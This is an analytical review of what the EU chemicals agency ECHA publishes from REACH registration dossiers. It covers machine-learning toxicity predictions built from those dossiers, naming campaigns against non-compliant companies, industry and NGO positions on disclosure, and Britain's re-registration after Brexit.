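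Findings from the published data are less certain than they look, because ECHA withholds the sources of company studies. Luechtefeld and colleagues warn that their estimates of animal use may count one study several times, since nothing in the public record identifies it as the same study. Duplicates could also affect comparisons of repeat tests. If one experiment appears twice, its results match exactly, which would make animal tests look more repeatable than they are. Differences in purity or method between real repeats would have the opposite effect. Publishing report numbers would let researchers remove the duplicates without revealing anything about the chemistry.

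### Training models to predict toxicity

The Johns Hopkins team then used the data to predict the hazards of untested chemicals from those of similar ones. It measured similarity with the Tanimoto index. Software checks each molecule for about 900 small structural features and calculates:

similarity = features that both molecules have ÷ features that at least one of them has

If two molecules share 45 features and have 60 distinct features between them, their similarity is 0.75. In a simple trial on skin allergy, the team predicted that each chemical would have the same result as its nearest neighbour. With a minimum similarity of 0.75, 2,288 of 3,024 chemicals had a neighbour, and the prediction was right 80% of the time. With a minimum of 0.95, it was right 92% of the time, but only 525 chemicals had a neighbour that close.

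A later model combined ECHA's data with other databases and used 74 properties of each chemical's neighbours, not just the hazard being predicted. It made 190,000 predictions across nine hazards, with a balanced accuracy of 87%, and correctly identified 89% of the toxic substances. Hartung compared these figures with the 81% and 69% for repeat animal tests and concluded that the software did better.

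That comparison deserves some caution. Hartung argues in his own review that a method judged against single animal tests cannot be more accurate than those tests are reproducible, unless it is overfitted or the reference data contain more information than one test. The team's explanation is that merging several sources gives more consistent data. This is plausible, but it also means that the model and the animal tests were not assessed in the same way.

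Some of the classifications may not be independent of each other either. Among substances without a key animal experiment on skin allergy, Luechtefeld and colleagues found almost 4,900 records in which the registrant had borrowed data from similar chemicals. If a registrant classified one solvent using data from another, a model that does the same will appear to be right. Hartung describes the classifications behind the test as based on animal data, which should limit this problem, but any borrowed ones that remained would make the model seem more accurate than it is.

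According to Food Packaging Forum's *Computational method outperforms animal tests*, ECHA's head of computational assessment, Mike Rasenberg, called the work "a good initiative" but said that computers could not yet do all of toxicology. The article adds that Hartung and some colleagues were consultants to Underwriters Laboratories, the company developing the software commercially.

A more modest use of the dossiers is to screen substances for possible risks. *Potential emerging chemical risks in the food chain* describes how researchers applied a procedure from an earlier project, sponsored by the European Food Safety Authority, to the 15,021 substances then registered under REACH. They evaluated 2,336 of them and put 212 on a priority list. Regulators can use the list to decide which substances to examine first, but further research is needed to determine whether any of the 212 contaminates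 food.

### Test results for unidentified substances

Only 4,955 of the 9,801 substances in the Johns Hopkins database also appeared in PubChem, the large American database from which the team took its structural information. Because the model compares structures, it could not use the public test results for the other half.

One possible reason is confidentiality. If ECHA withholds a substance's name and structure, a modeller cannot use that substance, even if every test result is online. Another is that many industrial substances are mixtures of variable composition, such as reaction products or biological extracts, which no single structure can describe. Registrants can report the constituents to ECHA, but according to *The Next Frontier of Environmental Unknowns*, the published part is not always enough to identify such a substance unambiguously.

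Worldwide, many more chemicals are hard to identify from public records. *Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution* (Wang et al., 2020) combined 22 chemical inventories from 19 countries and regions and found more than 350,000 registered chemicals and mixtures, up to three times earlier estimates. Companies had claimed the identities of over 50,000 as confidential, and up to 70,000 more had ambiguous descriptions, together about a third of the total.

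*Toward Product Safety and Circularity*, a review of chemical databases, reports that even among substances with safety data in chemical inventories, about a third (43,500 of 128,700) have undisclosed identities.

These counts cover many legal systems and are weak evidence about ECHA in particular. Companies seldom claim confidentiality under REACH, so secret names are probably a much smaller problem in the EU than worldwide. Secrecy in one country can still hinder research in another, because scientists checking whether two inventories list the same chemical cannot match a confidential entry to anything.

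### Who may reuse the data?

The Johns Hopkins team had copied only public pages, but ECHA had concerns about ownership and republication. Hartung reports that the team agreed to use its database only for its own research and collaborations, and not to publish it without approval. Other scientists could therefore read the findings but not simply download the underlying data.

ECHA later released its own bulk download, under the restrictive terms of use described earlier. Hartung estimates that it lacks about 70% of the information on ECHA's website. Confidentiality claims explain very little of this gap, since they affected a limited amount of data in about 2% of dossiers, according to Food Packaging Forum. The main reason is ownership. CosmeticOBS reported that ECHA left out the full study summaries to respect the rights of the companies that had submitted them. Researchers can therefore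 read individual summaries on the website but cannot download them in the large numbers needed to train a model.

The terms also put the legal risk on users, who must get permission from anyone who holds rights in the data and pay the damages if a rightholder sues. ECHA takes no responsibility for the data's accuracy or completeness. CAS numbers, the standard reference numbers for chemicals, belong to the American Chemical Society, and users generally need its permission to redistribute them. Luechtefeld and colleagues had used these numbers to match ECHA's substances with entries in other toxicity databases.

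ECHA was more accommodating about model predictions. Hartung cites ECHA's 2017 clarification that a registrant needs the owner's permission to borrow protected data from a single substance, but not to use a model's prediction. The distinction makes commercial sense because borrowing a company's study replaces a purchase from that company, while a prediction based on thousands of studies doesn't replace the purchase of any particular one.

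Modellers' work is easier for others to check when the data is openly licensed. *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity* (January 2026) used toxicity values from two published datasets and chemical structures from American public databases. All the data it used and generated was put on GitHub, along with predictions for a large set of marketed chemicals.

### Which errors can a reader find?

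Gaps and contradictions are the easiest errors to find in published dossiers. A reader can see when a registrant has given no hazard conclusion, has drawn two different conclusions about the same exposure, or has given a study the top rating while admitting it has a flaw. Where the starting dose and assessment factors are public, anyone can check the registrant's arithmetic by dividing the dose by the factors. One registrant challenged ECHA before its Board of Appeal for accepting another registrant's dossier as complete when it lacked basic data, and the Board agreed that ECHA's automated check was inadequate.

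Comparing a result with those for similar chemicals can expose less obvious errors. If five related solvents damage the liver at 50 milligrams and a sixth appears harmless at 1,000, a toxicologist would want to know why. But if the Johns Hopkins figures are right, a repeat test misses a toxic effect about three times in ten, so a single unexpected negative result may be due to chance. Such a result is a good reason to ask for the study report, but it is weak evidence that the company did anything wrong.

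Readers need the full study report to check whether a summary is faithful to it. Analysing the summary alone cannot reveal a mistake in the statistics, a departure from the protocol, a doubtful reading of a slide or a finding that the registrant left out, such as the solvent study's two rats with enlarged livers. Ingre-Khans and colleagues recount that ClientEarth compared summaries with the original studies in 2013 for five substances that disrupt hormones, and found that registrants had omitted important information. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for most key studies, because the originals are unpublished company reports. ECHA can demand the reports, but checking every summary this way would take far more time than it has.

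A company might also leave out an entire study, although REACH requires it to use all the relevant information available to it. Suppose it tests a toxic solvent three times, and each test independently has a 69% chance of detecting the toxicity. The chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.69³, or about 67%. If the company submits only a test that missed it, the summary and the full report will both be accurate, but neither will mention the other two tests. To discover them, a regulator would need a list of every test the company had commissioned.

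## How have campaign groups used disclosure to expose non-compliant companies?

Campaign groups have identified companies mainly by starting with a list of problem substances and using ECHA's website to find out who registered them. The Swedish group ChemSec drew up its own list of hazardous chemicals. The German environmental charity BUND got its list, of substances with missing safety data, from a federal agency, and in 2019 it accused 654 companies of breaking the law. Both projects attracted attention, but there is little evidence that either led companies to improve their data.

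### The German survey

BUND's list came from a project by two German federal bodies, the Environment Agency (UBA) and the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). According to ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015), they checked 1,932 dossiers by hand in five months. All were for older substances registered at 1,000 tonnes a year or more. Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (*REACH Compliance*, 2015) looked for data on the effects that matter most to regulators, such as genetic damage, harm to fertility and build-up in living things. Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2018) describes a second stage, which examined 1,814 dossiers more closely, including companies' reasons for leaving out tests.

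The agencies reported totals and did not name substances or companies. BfR found that, on average across eight types of information, about a third of the dossiers met the requirement and another third lacked important data. It could not reach a conclusion on the rest. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) later surveyed substances registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes and found that at least 24% of the entries they assessed did not comply.

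The European Environmental Bureau (EEB) is a network of campaign groups that includes BUND. Its press release *Named* (2019) reports that German officials announced in 2015 that only one of the 1,814 dossiers met every requirement. This more alarming figure is compatible with BfR's averages. A dossier with an independent one-in-three chance of meeting each of eight requirements would have a 1 in 6,561 chance of meeting them all. The figure does not mean that the other 1,813 dossiers broke the rules, because BfR could not judge many of the entries.

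### From 940 substances to 654 companies

The 2015 announcement prompted BUND to ask for details. In March 2018 BfR identified 940 substances that it had "assessed as non-compliant", but it refused to name the nearly 7,000 companies involved, citing commercial confidentiality. BfR is a German body, so German law, not the EU's Regulation 1049/2001, governed the request. EEB mentions only "freedom of information rules", not the statute. Claims Journal's *Chemicals in Consumer Goods Are Seen Escaping Safety Checks* (2019), a Bloomberg story, says the information came from ECHA, but EEB's account is more detailed and probably right.

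BfR's refusal gave the companies limited protection, because ECHA had been publishing most registrants' names since 2012 and BUND could look up the companies behind a substance for itself. It was much harder to find out whether they had filled the gaps since March 2014, when BfR collected its data. *Chemical Evaluation*, a report for EEB by Loonen, Romano and colleagues (2019), explains that ECHA's website showed only the date of the latest update and not what had changed, so a new date could mean anything from a new cancer study to a new telephone number. BUND could compare the two versions only if someone had kept a copy of the old one.

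BUND therefore counted only dossiers that the lead registrant had not updated at all. By 13 April 2019 it had confirmed 41 of these, which listed 654 companies, including 169 in Germany and 80 in the United Kingdom. The companies included BASF, Dow Chemical, ExxonMobil, L'Oréal and Michelin. BUND and EEB announced the results on 21 May.

The 41 dossiers are about 4% of the 940, but companies had not necessarily corrected the rest. BUND could not establish the status of around 700 substances, partly because ECHA usually did not show which company was the lead registrant. Companies had kept their names confidential in only 124 cases, so confidentiality claims were a smaller obstacle than the missing update histories.

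EEB estimated that Europe used between 12 and 121 million tonnes of the 41 chemicals a year. The range is wide because the top of a published tonnage band is usually ten times the bottom. One of the 41, the plasticiser dibutyl phthalate, was in the 1,000 to 10,000 tonne band. The release lists hazards that regulators already knew about, including possible harm to unborn children, but describes the companies' own hazard identification as "missing or incomplete".

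### Is a data gap a breach?

EEB wrote that the 654 companies were breaking the law "according to the German investigation". But BfR cautioned that its results did not show that all the dossiers in question were incomplete, because REACH allows companies to omit tests with justification. The German agencies acknowledged that their evaluation was not a formal compliance check, according to ChemistryViews' *Improvement of REACH Registration Dossiers*. In the first stage, "compliant" meant that a dossier met the project's own screening criteria.

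Some press coverage was less cautious. Claims Journal described the companies as linked to dossiers with insufficient safety data, but Euronews' *Hundreds of brands across EU breaking bloc's chemical safety rules* (2019) reported that all 654 companies were breaking EU law.

In a formal check, a company has 30 days to comment on ECHA's draft decision, according to the agency's guide for registrants, *How to act in dossier evaluation*. ECHA then sends the draft to national authorities, which can propose changes. If they do, a committee of member states must agree unanimously before ECHA can adopt the decision. The company can still appeal, which suspends the decision.

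A missing study can also be lawful if the company is still waiting for permission to do the test. Sometimes the authorities cause the delay. Between 2011 and 2014 the member states failed to agree on 216 draft decisions about reproductive toxicity tests, and the Commission did not deal with them until 2017, according to ECHA's progress report for that year.

Most of the 654 companies had also relied on a lead registrant for the safety data. EEB points out that every member of a joint registration is still responsible for the dossier. This is a fair legal point, but an importer that paid for access to a faulty set of studies is less to blame than the company that assembled it.

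These objections weaken the claim that BUND had proved 654 breaches, but they do less to defend the 41 dossiers, many of which probably did have real gaps. BfR had classed those dossiers as non-compliant, separately from the cases it could not judge, and the lead registrants had then left them unchanged for five years. BfR also said that its results agreed with ECHA's own reviews, which had found that only about a third of dossiers needed no more data.

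### How industry and ECHA replied

Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, called BUND's action "not helpful at all". Cefic's director complained that BUND was shaming companies already working hard on their dossiers, according to CHEManager's *CEFIC Working to Improve REACh Compliance*. Cefic promised an action plan by July 2019, with measures to be completed by the end of 2027. Claims Journal reported that an industry lobby group admitted shortfalls in some studies.

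ECHA and the campaigners disagreed about who could take a substance off the market. EEB said that only ECHA had this power and that it had used it only three times across around 95,000 registrations. According to CIRS's *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers*, ECHA held that it could not revoke market access on the basis of a compliance check and that enforcement was up to national authorities. EEB wanted ECHA to repeat the completeness check on the dossiers BfR had identified.

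There seems to be no published follow-up of the 41 dossiers, so it is unclear how many of them the companies later corrected.

### ChemSec's list of producers

ChemSec's project concerned the hazards of substances rather than gaps in their dossiers. Companies can legally sell many of the chemicals on its "Substitute it Now" (SIN) list, so being listed as a producer of one is not evidence of a breach.

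In December 2012, the month after ECHA began publishing registrants' names, ChemSec looked up every substance on its SIN List and recorded the registrants. It left out service providers, which register substances for others without making or importing them, and grouped subsidiaries under their parent companies (ChemSec, 2013). It released the results in March 2013 (*REACH reveals the companies behind the SIN List chemicals*, 2013).

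The database now covers the United States as well as Europe. In ChemSec's *Search the list of SIN producers*, the entry for BASF lists 150 hazardous chemicals. Thirty are persistent, a category that includes PFAS, but the entry does not give a separate figure for PFAS. Fifty are on the EU's candidate list for authorisation, and eight already need authorisation. The entry also refers buyers to ChemSec's marketplace for alternatives.

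A count like this tends to make large companies look worse, because they make more chemicals of every kind. It also treats a few tonnes used inside a sealed reactor the same as thousands of tonnes used in consumer products. ChemSec's *The SIN Producers List for Investors* (2014) presents the counts as a first step and suggests that investors ask a company what share of its production involves hazardous chemicals, how much profit those chemicals bring in and whether it is developing alternatives.

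Some investors and analysts have used ChemSec's work. ChemSec's 2014 publication quotes an investor who found the SIN list very helpful. The corporate ratings firm CSRHub takes data on 628 companies from the producer list, according to its *ChemSec SIN Producers*. Chemycal's *Dow Jones Sustainability Indices DJSI More emphasis on corporate chemicals management* reports that a Dow Jones sustainability index gave more weight to how companies manage chemicals. It mentions the SIN list in explaining why investors care about hazardous chemicals, but this does not show that the producer list influenced the index.

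Companies that stopped making a chemical because of the list are harder to find. Food Packaging Forum's *SIN Producers List* reports that, in ChemSec's 2017 update, three of the five largest producers (BASF, Dow Chemical and Eastman Chemical) had increased their volumes since 2016, and only LyondellBasell had reduced them. These figures are uncertain because ECHA did not publish tonnages for individual companies and the article does not explain how ChemSec estimated them, but they show no sign that the publicity had reduced production.

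More recent disclosures have also identified companies that were acting legally. For example, a weedkiller exporter lost its case against ECHA in September 2025, although EU law allowed its sales abroad. Since July 2026, campaigners have been able to search ECHA's classification inventory for companies that classify a substance as less hazardous than their competitors do, but the less hazardous classification may be correct.

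### What ECHA publishes about its own checks

BUND had to use a German survey because ECHA does not publish a list of companies whose dossiers have failed a compliance check. But since December 2012, ECHA has published the decisions in which it demands missing data. It first shows the company the version it intends to publish, and it redacts personal data and any information that it accepts would harm the company commercially if disclosed.

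ECHA has since added more information about its checks, most of it organised by substance:

- In 2015 it began regularly updating a public list of substances it might check.
- It later added a page showing which substances it is assessing and what stage each check has reached.
- Its report on 2020 included, for the first time, a list of the substances evaluated that year, according to CIRS's *2020 compliance check results*.

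Food Packaging Forum reported that in 2019 ECHA began sending its decisions to every registrant whose dossier does not comply, instead of mainly to lead registrants. The change puts more companies under a legal duty to act but does not make their names public.

ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* (2020) says that the dossier for potassium permanganate lacks a study of prenatal development in a second species and an extended reproductive study in rats. ECHA wanted the extended study partly because an earlier rat experiment had found damage to sperm production and changes in the brain. The companies had until 18 November 2022 to supply both studies. The public version includes these details but leaves blank the table of companies to which ECHA sent the decision.

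A reader who tried to fill in the table from ECHA's list of registrants could easily accuse the wrong company, most obviously the lead registrant, which had submitted its own information separately on both points. One company that did receive the decision objected that it had paid for the shared data and should not have to do the studies. ECHA asked for proof that the payment covered the relevant studies, received only general records, and upheld its demand that the company do them.

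ClientEarth argues that this kind of secrecy is unfair to companies that follow the rules, because it leaves all of them under suspicion. It also criticises ECHA for not publishing draft decisions that companies head off, before they become final, by updating their dossiers. Of 1,536 compliance checks between 2009 and 2015, 247 ended this way, about one in six. ClientEarth thinks companies therefore have a reason to wait until ECHA catches them. It wants ECHA to publish these cases along with the corrections, so readers can see that the company responded.

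### Does naming companies improve compliance?

Loonen and colleagues recommend naming compliant and non-compliant companies, or giving each checked dossier a traffic-light rating. They argue that companies care about their reputation, whereas checks are unlikely and national authorities often respond to breaches only with advice. Their argument is plausible, but the best data on what makes companies update their dossiers come from measures that did not publicly name companies.

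ECHA studied updates between 2015 and 2017. In an average year, 13.4% of substances received at least one update. ECHA compared this with the rates for substances on its public list of possible checks and for substances whose registrants had received a targeted letter.

| Measure | Public? | Names companies? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of substances ECHA might check | Yes | No | An update was about 2.5 times as likely as usual |
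| Targeted letters from ECHA | No | No | An update was about 3 times as likely as usual |
| ECHA's formal decisions, up to 2017 | Partly | Often blanked out | Companies filled about 85% of the gaps that ECHA rechecked |
| BUND's publication | Yes | Yes | No follow-up found |

The private letters did slightly better than the public list. Companies could tell from either one that an authority was interested in their substance, so the list's effect may have come from fear of an inspection rather than publicity.

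These updates did not necessarily improve the data, and ECHA did not examine whether they did. After ECHA's 2017 letters, companies updated their registrations for about 40% of the substances within four months, mostly to revise information on uses and tonnages. They revised the hazard data only in some cases.

There is better evidence that companies correct their dossiers after formal decisions than after being publicly named. The 85% figure in the table, which Loonen and colleagues report, comes from ECHA's follow-up checks. Companies also responded quickly to the Commission's decisions on reproductive toxicity tests. For 98 individual substances, they updated about half of the dossiers with a proposal for the test and about 40% with an argument for meeting the requirement in another way. They missed the 90-day deadline for fewer than 10%.

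BUND's publication may have strengthened a policy change that was already under way, but its effect is hard to judge. ECHA had made dossier quality a priority in its plan for 2019 to 2023, and in March 2019 it had asked national authorities to prioritise enforcing its decisions. Two days after BUND's publication, Chemical Watch reported that ECHA would quadruple its compliance checks, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH investigation flags non-compliant companies*. The Commission raised the legal minimum for these checks the following year.

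Following up BUND's 41 dossiers could provide a better test. At the average rate, companies would update five or six of them in a year without any publicity, so a few updates would be little evidence that publicity had worked. Researchers would need to compare the 41 with similar dossiers whose registrants BUND had not named, and check whether companies had supplied the missing studies.

The case for naming a company is stronger once it has missed the deadline in a final decision. By then ECHA has heard the company's arguments and given reasons, and the time for an appeal has passed, so the objection that a gap is not yet a proven breach is much weaker. ECHA reports such cases to the national authorities in a "statement of non-compliance", and 76 of these were unresolved at the end of 2017. ClientEarth found that ECHA did not publish them, although they would be a much firmer basis for naming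 companies than a five-year-old survey.

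## Does ECHA publish too much or too little?

Industry broadly accepts what ECHA publishes but opposes going much further, while campaign groups want more. In its response to an EU call for evidence on access to chemicals data, Cefic (2022), the industry's European association, supports publishing study summaries but opposes publishing full study reports or companies' tonnages. In its 2017 report, ClientEarth asked ECHA for each registrant's tonnage band, full exposure scenarios, the reasons behind confidentiality claims and the names of companies that break the rules.

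Neither side has much direct evidence. Cefic names no company that lost business because of something on ECHA's website, and ClientEarth relies mostly on what investors and citizens could do with more data. The best test is Great Britain, which left the EU without a copy of ECHA's database.

### What could a competitor learn?

A rival can learn how a company makes a substance from some items in its dossier. ECHA explains in its manual for registrants that impurities may reveal the production process, including the method of purification. For example, if a solvent contains traces of a chlorinated by-product, a rival may infer that the manufacturer used a process involving chlorine. If the by-product is missing, the rival may be able to rule that process out. A company outside the EU can also use the tonnage band to judge whether the European market is large enough to be worth entering.

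These risks are real, but companies can pay a modest fee to ask ECHA to withhold both items, and they seldom claim confidentiality for anything. A company that expected to lose a valuable process would have good reason to pay, so the low number of claims suggests that most companies do not expect serious harm from the items ECHA publishes. This inference does not extend to the items that ECHA always keeps offline, such as exact tonnages.

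Cefic is firmest that ECHA should go on withholding projected volumes and commercial relationships, which it says are central to business strategy and potentially sensitive under competition law. The competition argument is a good one for exact tonnages. If four manufacturers of a solvent could see each other's exact output every year, each could tell whether the others were holding back supply, and they would find it easier to keep prices up together. Secrecy about exact tonnages therefore protects customers as well as manufacturers. The argument is much weaker for a band of 100 to 1,000 tonnes.

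Cefic has a similar worry about a register of studies, in which companies and laboratories would notify the authorities of tests before running them. Such a register would help regulators find unfavourable tests that a company had left out of its dossier. Cefic accepts the idea in principle and says notification might be acceptable for tests on vertebrate animals. But it fears that notifying every study early would reveal research plans and create much paperwork, while laboratories outside the EU would escape the duty. The concern about research plans is reasonable while a product is in development, but it mostly disappears once the company has registered the substance, so the authorities could keep notifications confidential until then.

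### Does a published study lose its value?

Cefic's main concern is free riding. A company that pays for a study expects competitors who rely on it to share the cost, and Cefic argues that companies will invest less in testing if others can use the results without paying.

Within the EU, REACH largely prevents this, because reading a study summary doesn't give a company the right to register with it. Suppose three companies split the €90,000 cost of a rat study equally. If a fourth wants to rely on the study and all four agree to equal shares, it pays €22,500 and each of the others gets €7,500 back. Under EU rules, data-sharing agreements are expected to itemise study costs and adjust everyone's share when a new registrant joins, according to HBW Insight's *EC Adopts Reg Clarifying REACH Joint Submission, Data-Sharing Duties*.

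ECHA can ask for proof of permission, such as a letter of access from the study's owner. It did so in the potassium permanganate case but called the request exceptional, so it evidently does not demand such letters from everyone.

The protection also has limits:

- It lasts only twelve years, which means until 2030 for summaries submitted for the 2018 deadline.
- It covers data submitted for registration. Cefic says there is no clear equivalent for data that companies submit in other REACH procedures, such as restrictions.
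- EU law cannot make a regulator in another country ask who owns a study.

The third limit worries companies most, but there is little evidence that their data is reused abroad without payment. *The global value of substance data*, a trade article, reports that owners of REACH studies have faced many complications when negotiating over data for South Korea. Korean companies would have had little reason to negotiate if they could simply have copied the data from ECHA's website.

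Cefic's point about incentives is also weaker under REACH than it would be elsewhere, because companies have to supply data to keep selling their chemicals. Free riding would mainly change who pays for the data. It could still discourage a company from doing more tests than the law requires, or encourage it to wait for a competitor to register first.

Full study reports would probably be easier to misuse than summaries, as Cefic says. A company that has only the summary from ECHA's website cannot satisfy a foreign regulator that insists on the full report, but it could download and submit the report if ECHA published it. REACH could bar companies from using published reports to register, as it does with summaries, but only for registration in the EU. However, nobody can tell from a summary alone whether it leaves out something important. Cefic praises the summary format for including an assessment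 of the study's validity, but the registrant writes that assessment, and registrants rate their own side's reports much higher than journal articles.

### Who would use more data, and would they misread it?

Cefic suggests that further disclosure would mainly benefit businesses. ECHA received 61 access-to-documents requests in 2021, and 54% came from industry and law firms. At EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, industry and law firms made roughly 30% of requests in 2017, while campaign groups and citizens made close to 40%.

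These figures are weak evidence about the public's interest in the data, because they cover about 33 business requests in a year and people who make formal requests may be quite different from people who read a website. If companies and their lawyers make most of the requests, companies also have a considerable interest in each other's information.

Competitors' interest in chemical data sometimes serves the aims of REACH. When a company applies for authorisation to keep using a very hazardous substance, ECHA invites others to suggest safer alternatives. ClientEarth found that ECHA withheld details such as the performance that customers required of the substance. Withholding these details protects the applicant's commercial interests but harms those of its rivals. A firm with a safer coating, for example, cannot easily show that it would work without knowing how much heat or wear it must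 withstand.

Cefic also warns about the administrative burden of publishing data. Since 2021, a law has required EFSA to publish much more of the data behind applications. Cefic reports that EFSA finished 63% of its scientific work on regulated products on time in 2022, down from 82.8% in 2019. However, Cefic does not separate the effect of publishing data from the effects of the law's other new duties or of other changes over those three years.

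Another objection to publishing more is that outsiders will misread raw data. Cefic notes that scientific data usually comes with limits on its use, and says that these must accompany it. This is a reason to publish more context, and a full study report contains more of it than a summary. The clearest misreading so far came from missing information, when Euronews treated the data gaps that BUND had publicised as proven breaches.

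Readers could make other mistakes with full reports. In the earlier solvent example, a campaigner could find the two rats with enlarged livers and announce that the solvent damages the liver at 50 milligrams. The company could then point to the pathologist's explanation in the same report, and a toxicologist could judge who was right.

### What has changed since ClientEarth's report?

ECHA has met some of ClientEarth's demands in part, but has not met any of the four in full.

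| ClientEarth's demand in 2017 | ECHA's practice since then |
|---|---|
| Each registrant's tonnage band | Still publishes only a combined band for each substance |
| Full exposure scenarios | Publishes some elements unless it accepts a confidentiality claim, but never the chemical safety report |
| Reasons for confidentiality claims | Shows where most claims apply, but has no procedure for publishing the company's reasons |
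| Names of non-compliant companies | Shows the status of checks by substance, but often removes company names from its decisions |

ClientEarth's best argument for publishing individual tonnage bands is that they determine which tests each company must provide. If ten companies each register 150 tonnes of a solvent, the website shows a combined band of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A reader might conclude that the tests required above 1,000 tonnes are missing, when none of the ten companies has to provide them. The website would show the same band for a single company registering 1,500 tonnes, which does have to provide them.

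ClientEarth also argues that ECHA has misread the law. Article 119 uses the same bands that determine each company's test requirements, and it lets a company claim that the band is confidential. ClientEarth says such a claim would make no sense for a combined figure, which cannot be sensitive for any one company. But a combined figure can reveal a company's tonnage to its only rival. The article also refers to the band in which "a particular substance" has been registered, which fits a combined figure at least as well as an individual one. ClientEarth's case is stronger as a proposal to change the rules than as a reading of the current ones.

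There seems to be no report of harm from the table of individual tonnage bands that ECHA gave ClientEarth and ChemSec in 2011. ECHA could publish the number of registrants in each band without naming them, so that readers could tell whether the most demanding tests were due. It would need to make an exception for substances with very few suppliers.

Exposure scenarios are more commercially sensitive. ClientEarth complained that ECHA published only generic information about them, without exposure estimates or the protective measures for each use. It argued that the poor quality of many scenarios did not justify withholding these details, because publication would push companies to improve the scenarios. Workers could also use the published version to check the instructions they receive.

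The British government consulted on a proposal to collect more detailed information on uses and exposure and put it on a public register. According to the environment ministry's *Summary of responses and government response* (Defra, 2026), businesses of all sizes said that publishing all of it would be commercially damaging. Some suggested publishing only generic information, or the same information as ECHA. Industry therefore seems comfortable with ECHA's present level of detail, but would probably resist publication of full exposure scenarios. The consultation asked for opinions, so it does not establish how much damage publication would do.

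ECHA accepted 85% of confidentiality claims, which ClientEarth treated as a sign of lax scrutiny. Most of the claims may have been valid, so the rate alone is not evidence of that. But ClientEarth is right that outsiders have no way to check. In October 2017, it searched ECHA's database and found 800 results in which a company had kept confidential whether it had carried out a chemical safety assessment. ClientEarth could hardly imagine a justification for this.

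One possible explanation is that the assessment is compulsory from 10 tonnes a year, so a competitor who learns that it exists can infer that the company has passed that threshold. This seems a small thing to hide, and nobody outside ECHA and the companies knows whether it was the reason. Publishing a company's whole justification could defeat the purpose of the confidentiality claim, because the justification may describe the secret or the company's research. But ECHA could publish a sentence such as "there are only two suppliers" without revealing anything confidential.

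ECHA has made more progress on compliance checks, and its website now shows which ones are under way. ClientEarth's demand for names has had less success. One difficulty is that naming companies can reveal their tonnage. ECHA sends all the registrants concerned a single decision that groups its demands by tonnage level, and each company must meet only the demands for its own level. If ECHA published a list of the companies and the tests required of each, readers could work out each company's tonnage level. A company that objects to being named may therefore be protecting its market position as well as its reputation.

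EU lawmakers moved towards ClientEarth's position when they revised a related law, on classification and labelling. They required ECHA to start naming notifying companies in July 2026, according to ChemRadar (2026). The lawmakers evidently thought that most companies could tolerate being publicly linked to a hazardous substance.

### Britain without ECHA's database

About 20,000 substances on the market in Great Britain already had EU registrations before Brexit. When Britain left, the EU did not pass the data to the new British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE could read ECHA's website like anyone else, but it lost access to the unpublished parts of the dossiers.

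Britain kept the "no data, no market" rule in UK REACH, its own version of the law, so companies had to register the same substances again with HSE. To do this, they needed rights to studies that other companies often owned. Defra estimates that full re-registration would cost industry about £2 billion by 2030, or £100,000 per substance, though the total could range from £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion. A briefing for the Scottish Parliament attributes the cost to complex data-sharing agreements.

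Many of the summaries had been on ECHA's website for years, yet British companies still expected to pay for the right to use the studies or to repeat the tests. This is the best available evidence that publication does not destroy a study's commercial value. The £2 billion is a forecast of costs that companies have mostly not yet paid, and it includes administrative work, so it does not measure what the studies are worth. But the forecast would have been much smaller if anyone could have registered with a summary from the website.

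The UK government decided to reduce the cost by requiring less data. It consulted on a new model in 2024 and published its decision in March 2026. Companies will submit their conclusions about a substance's hazards without the detailed studies behind them, and HSE will be able to request more data later. The government also dropped its plan to collect extra information on uses and exposure.

About three-quarters of the 241 respondents agreed that leaving out the detailed hazard data would not compromise a high level of protection. However, 184 of the respondents were businesses or industry associations, and most of the nine NGOs and three charities disagreed.

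The new model comes close to the free riding that Cefic fears. A British company could take a derived no-effect level from ECHA's website and submit it to HSE without paying for the study behind it. Some respondents worried that they would infringe the owner's rights and might still have to pay. Others feared legal action by the EU or ECHA. But some expected no extra charge, because the groups of companies that owned the data had agreed to let members use it in Britain for free.

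Companies could not have prevented this by keeping their study summaries confidential, because ECHA always publishes derived no-effect levels and classifications. The most important choice was the British government's decision to stop requiring registrants to have rights to the studies. A study's value abroad seems to depend at least as much on what the foreign regulator requires as on what ECHA publishes.

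It is less clear whether HSE can regulate properly with so little data. Defra asked consultation respondents about its view that the regulator "does not need to hold a replica set of hazard data". Wildlife and Countryside Link (2026), a coalition of environmental groups, told Parliament that HSE could not credibly classify a substance differently from the EU without the studies behind the EU's conclusion. It added that requesting the data later would bring back the costs and delays the new model was supposed to avoid.

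Defra replied that HSE sets mandatory classifications in a separate process, using a broad range of evidence, and does not rely on companies' registrations. This answers only part of the objection, because HSE still needs a source for that evidence, and registrants reach their own conclusions about substances with no mandatory classification. If a company concludes that its solvent is harmless below 50 milligrams, HSE cannot check this from the number alone.

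The missing data matters less if Britain follows the EU, which the government now intends to do unless it has compelling reasons to diverge. Published conclusions may be enough for a regulator that adopts decisions made elsewhere, but they are not enough for one that wants to reach its own. Regulators inside the EU will get data more easily because a common platform will connect their agencies' data. Cefic supports reuse by EU authorities, provided that each one respects confidentiality decisions already made by another.

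Britain has repeatedly postponed the re-registration. The original deadlines were in 2023, 2025 and 2027, according to CIRS Group's *UK REACH transitional registration deadline extension regulation officially published* (2026). In 2023 the government moved them to 2026, 2028 and 2030. *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026*, in force since 6 August, moved them again, to October 2029, 2030 and 2031, and gave HSE until 2036 to finish its required compliance checks on these dossiers. The government had still not completed the legislation for the new model when CIRS Group wrote about the change in summer 2026.

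## How do other regulators treat the same kind of evidence?

Full study reports are generally not public under REACH, but three other regulators disclose many of those they receive. In the United States, a company generally cannot keep a chemical safety study confidential once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has it. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publish the kind of full study report that ECHA seldom receives.

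| | REACH | US chemicals law | EU medicines | EU food and pesticides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public by default | Test results, study summaries, classification | Health and safety studies | Clinical reports, after the decision on the medicine | Most of the application, with its studies |
| Who must justify secrecy | The company, for the second list in Article 119 | The company, except for certain exempt items | The company, passage by passage | The company, and only for items on a closed list |
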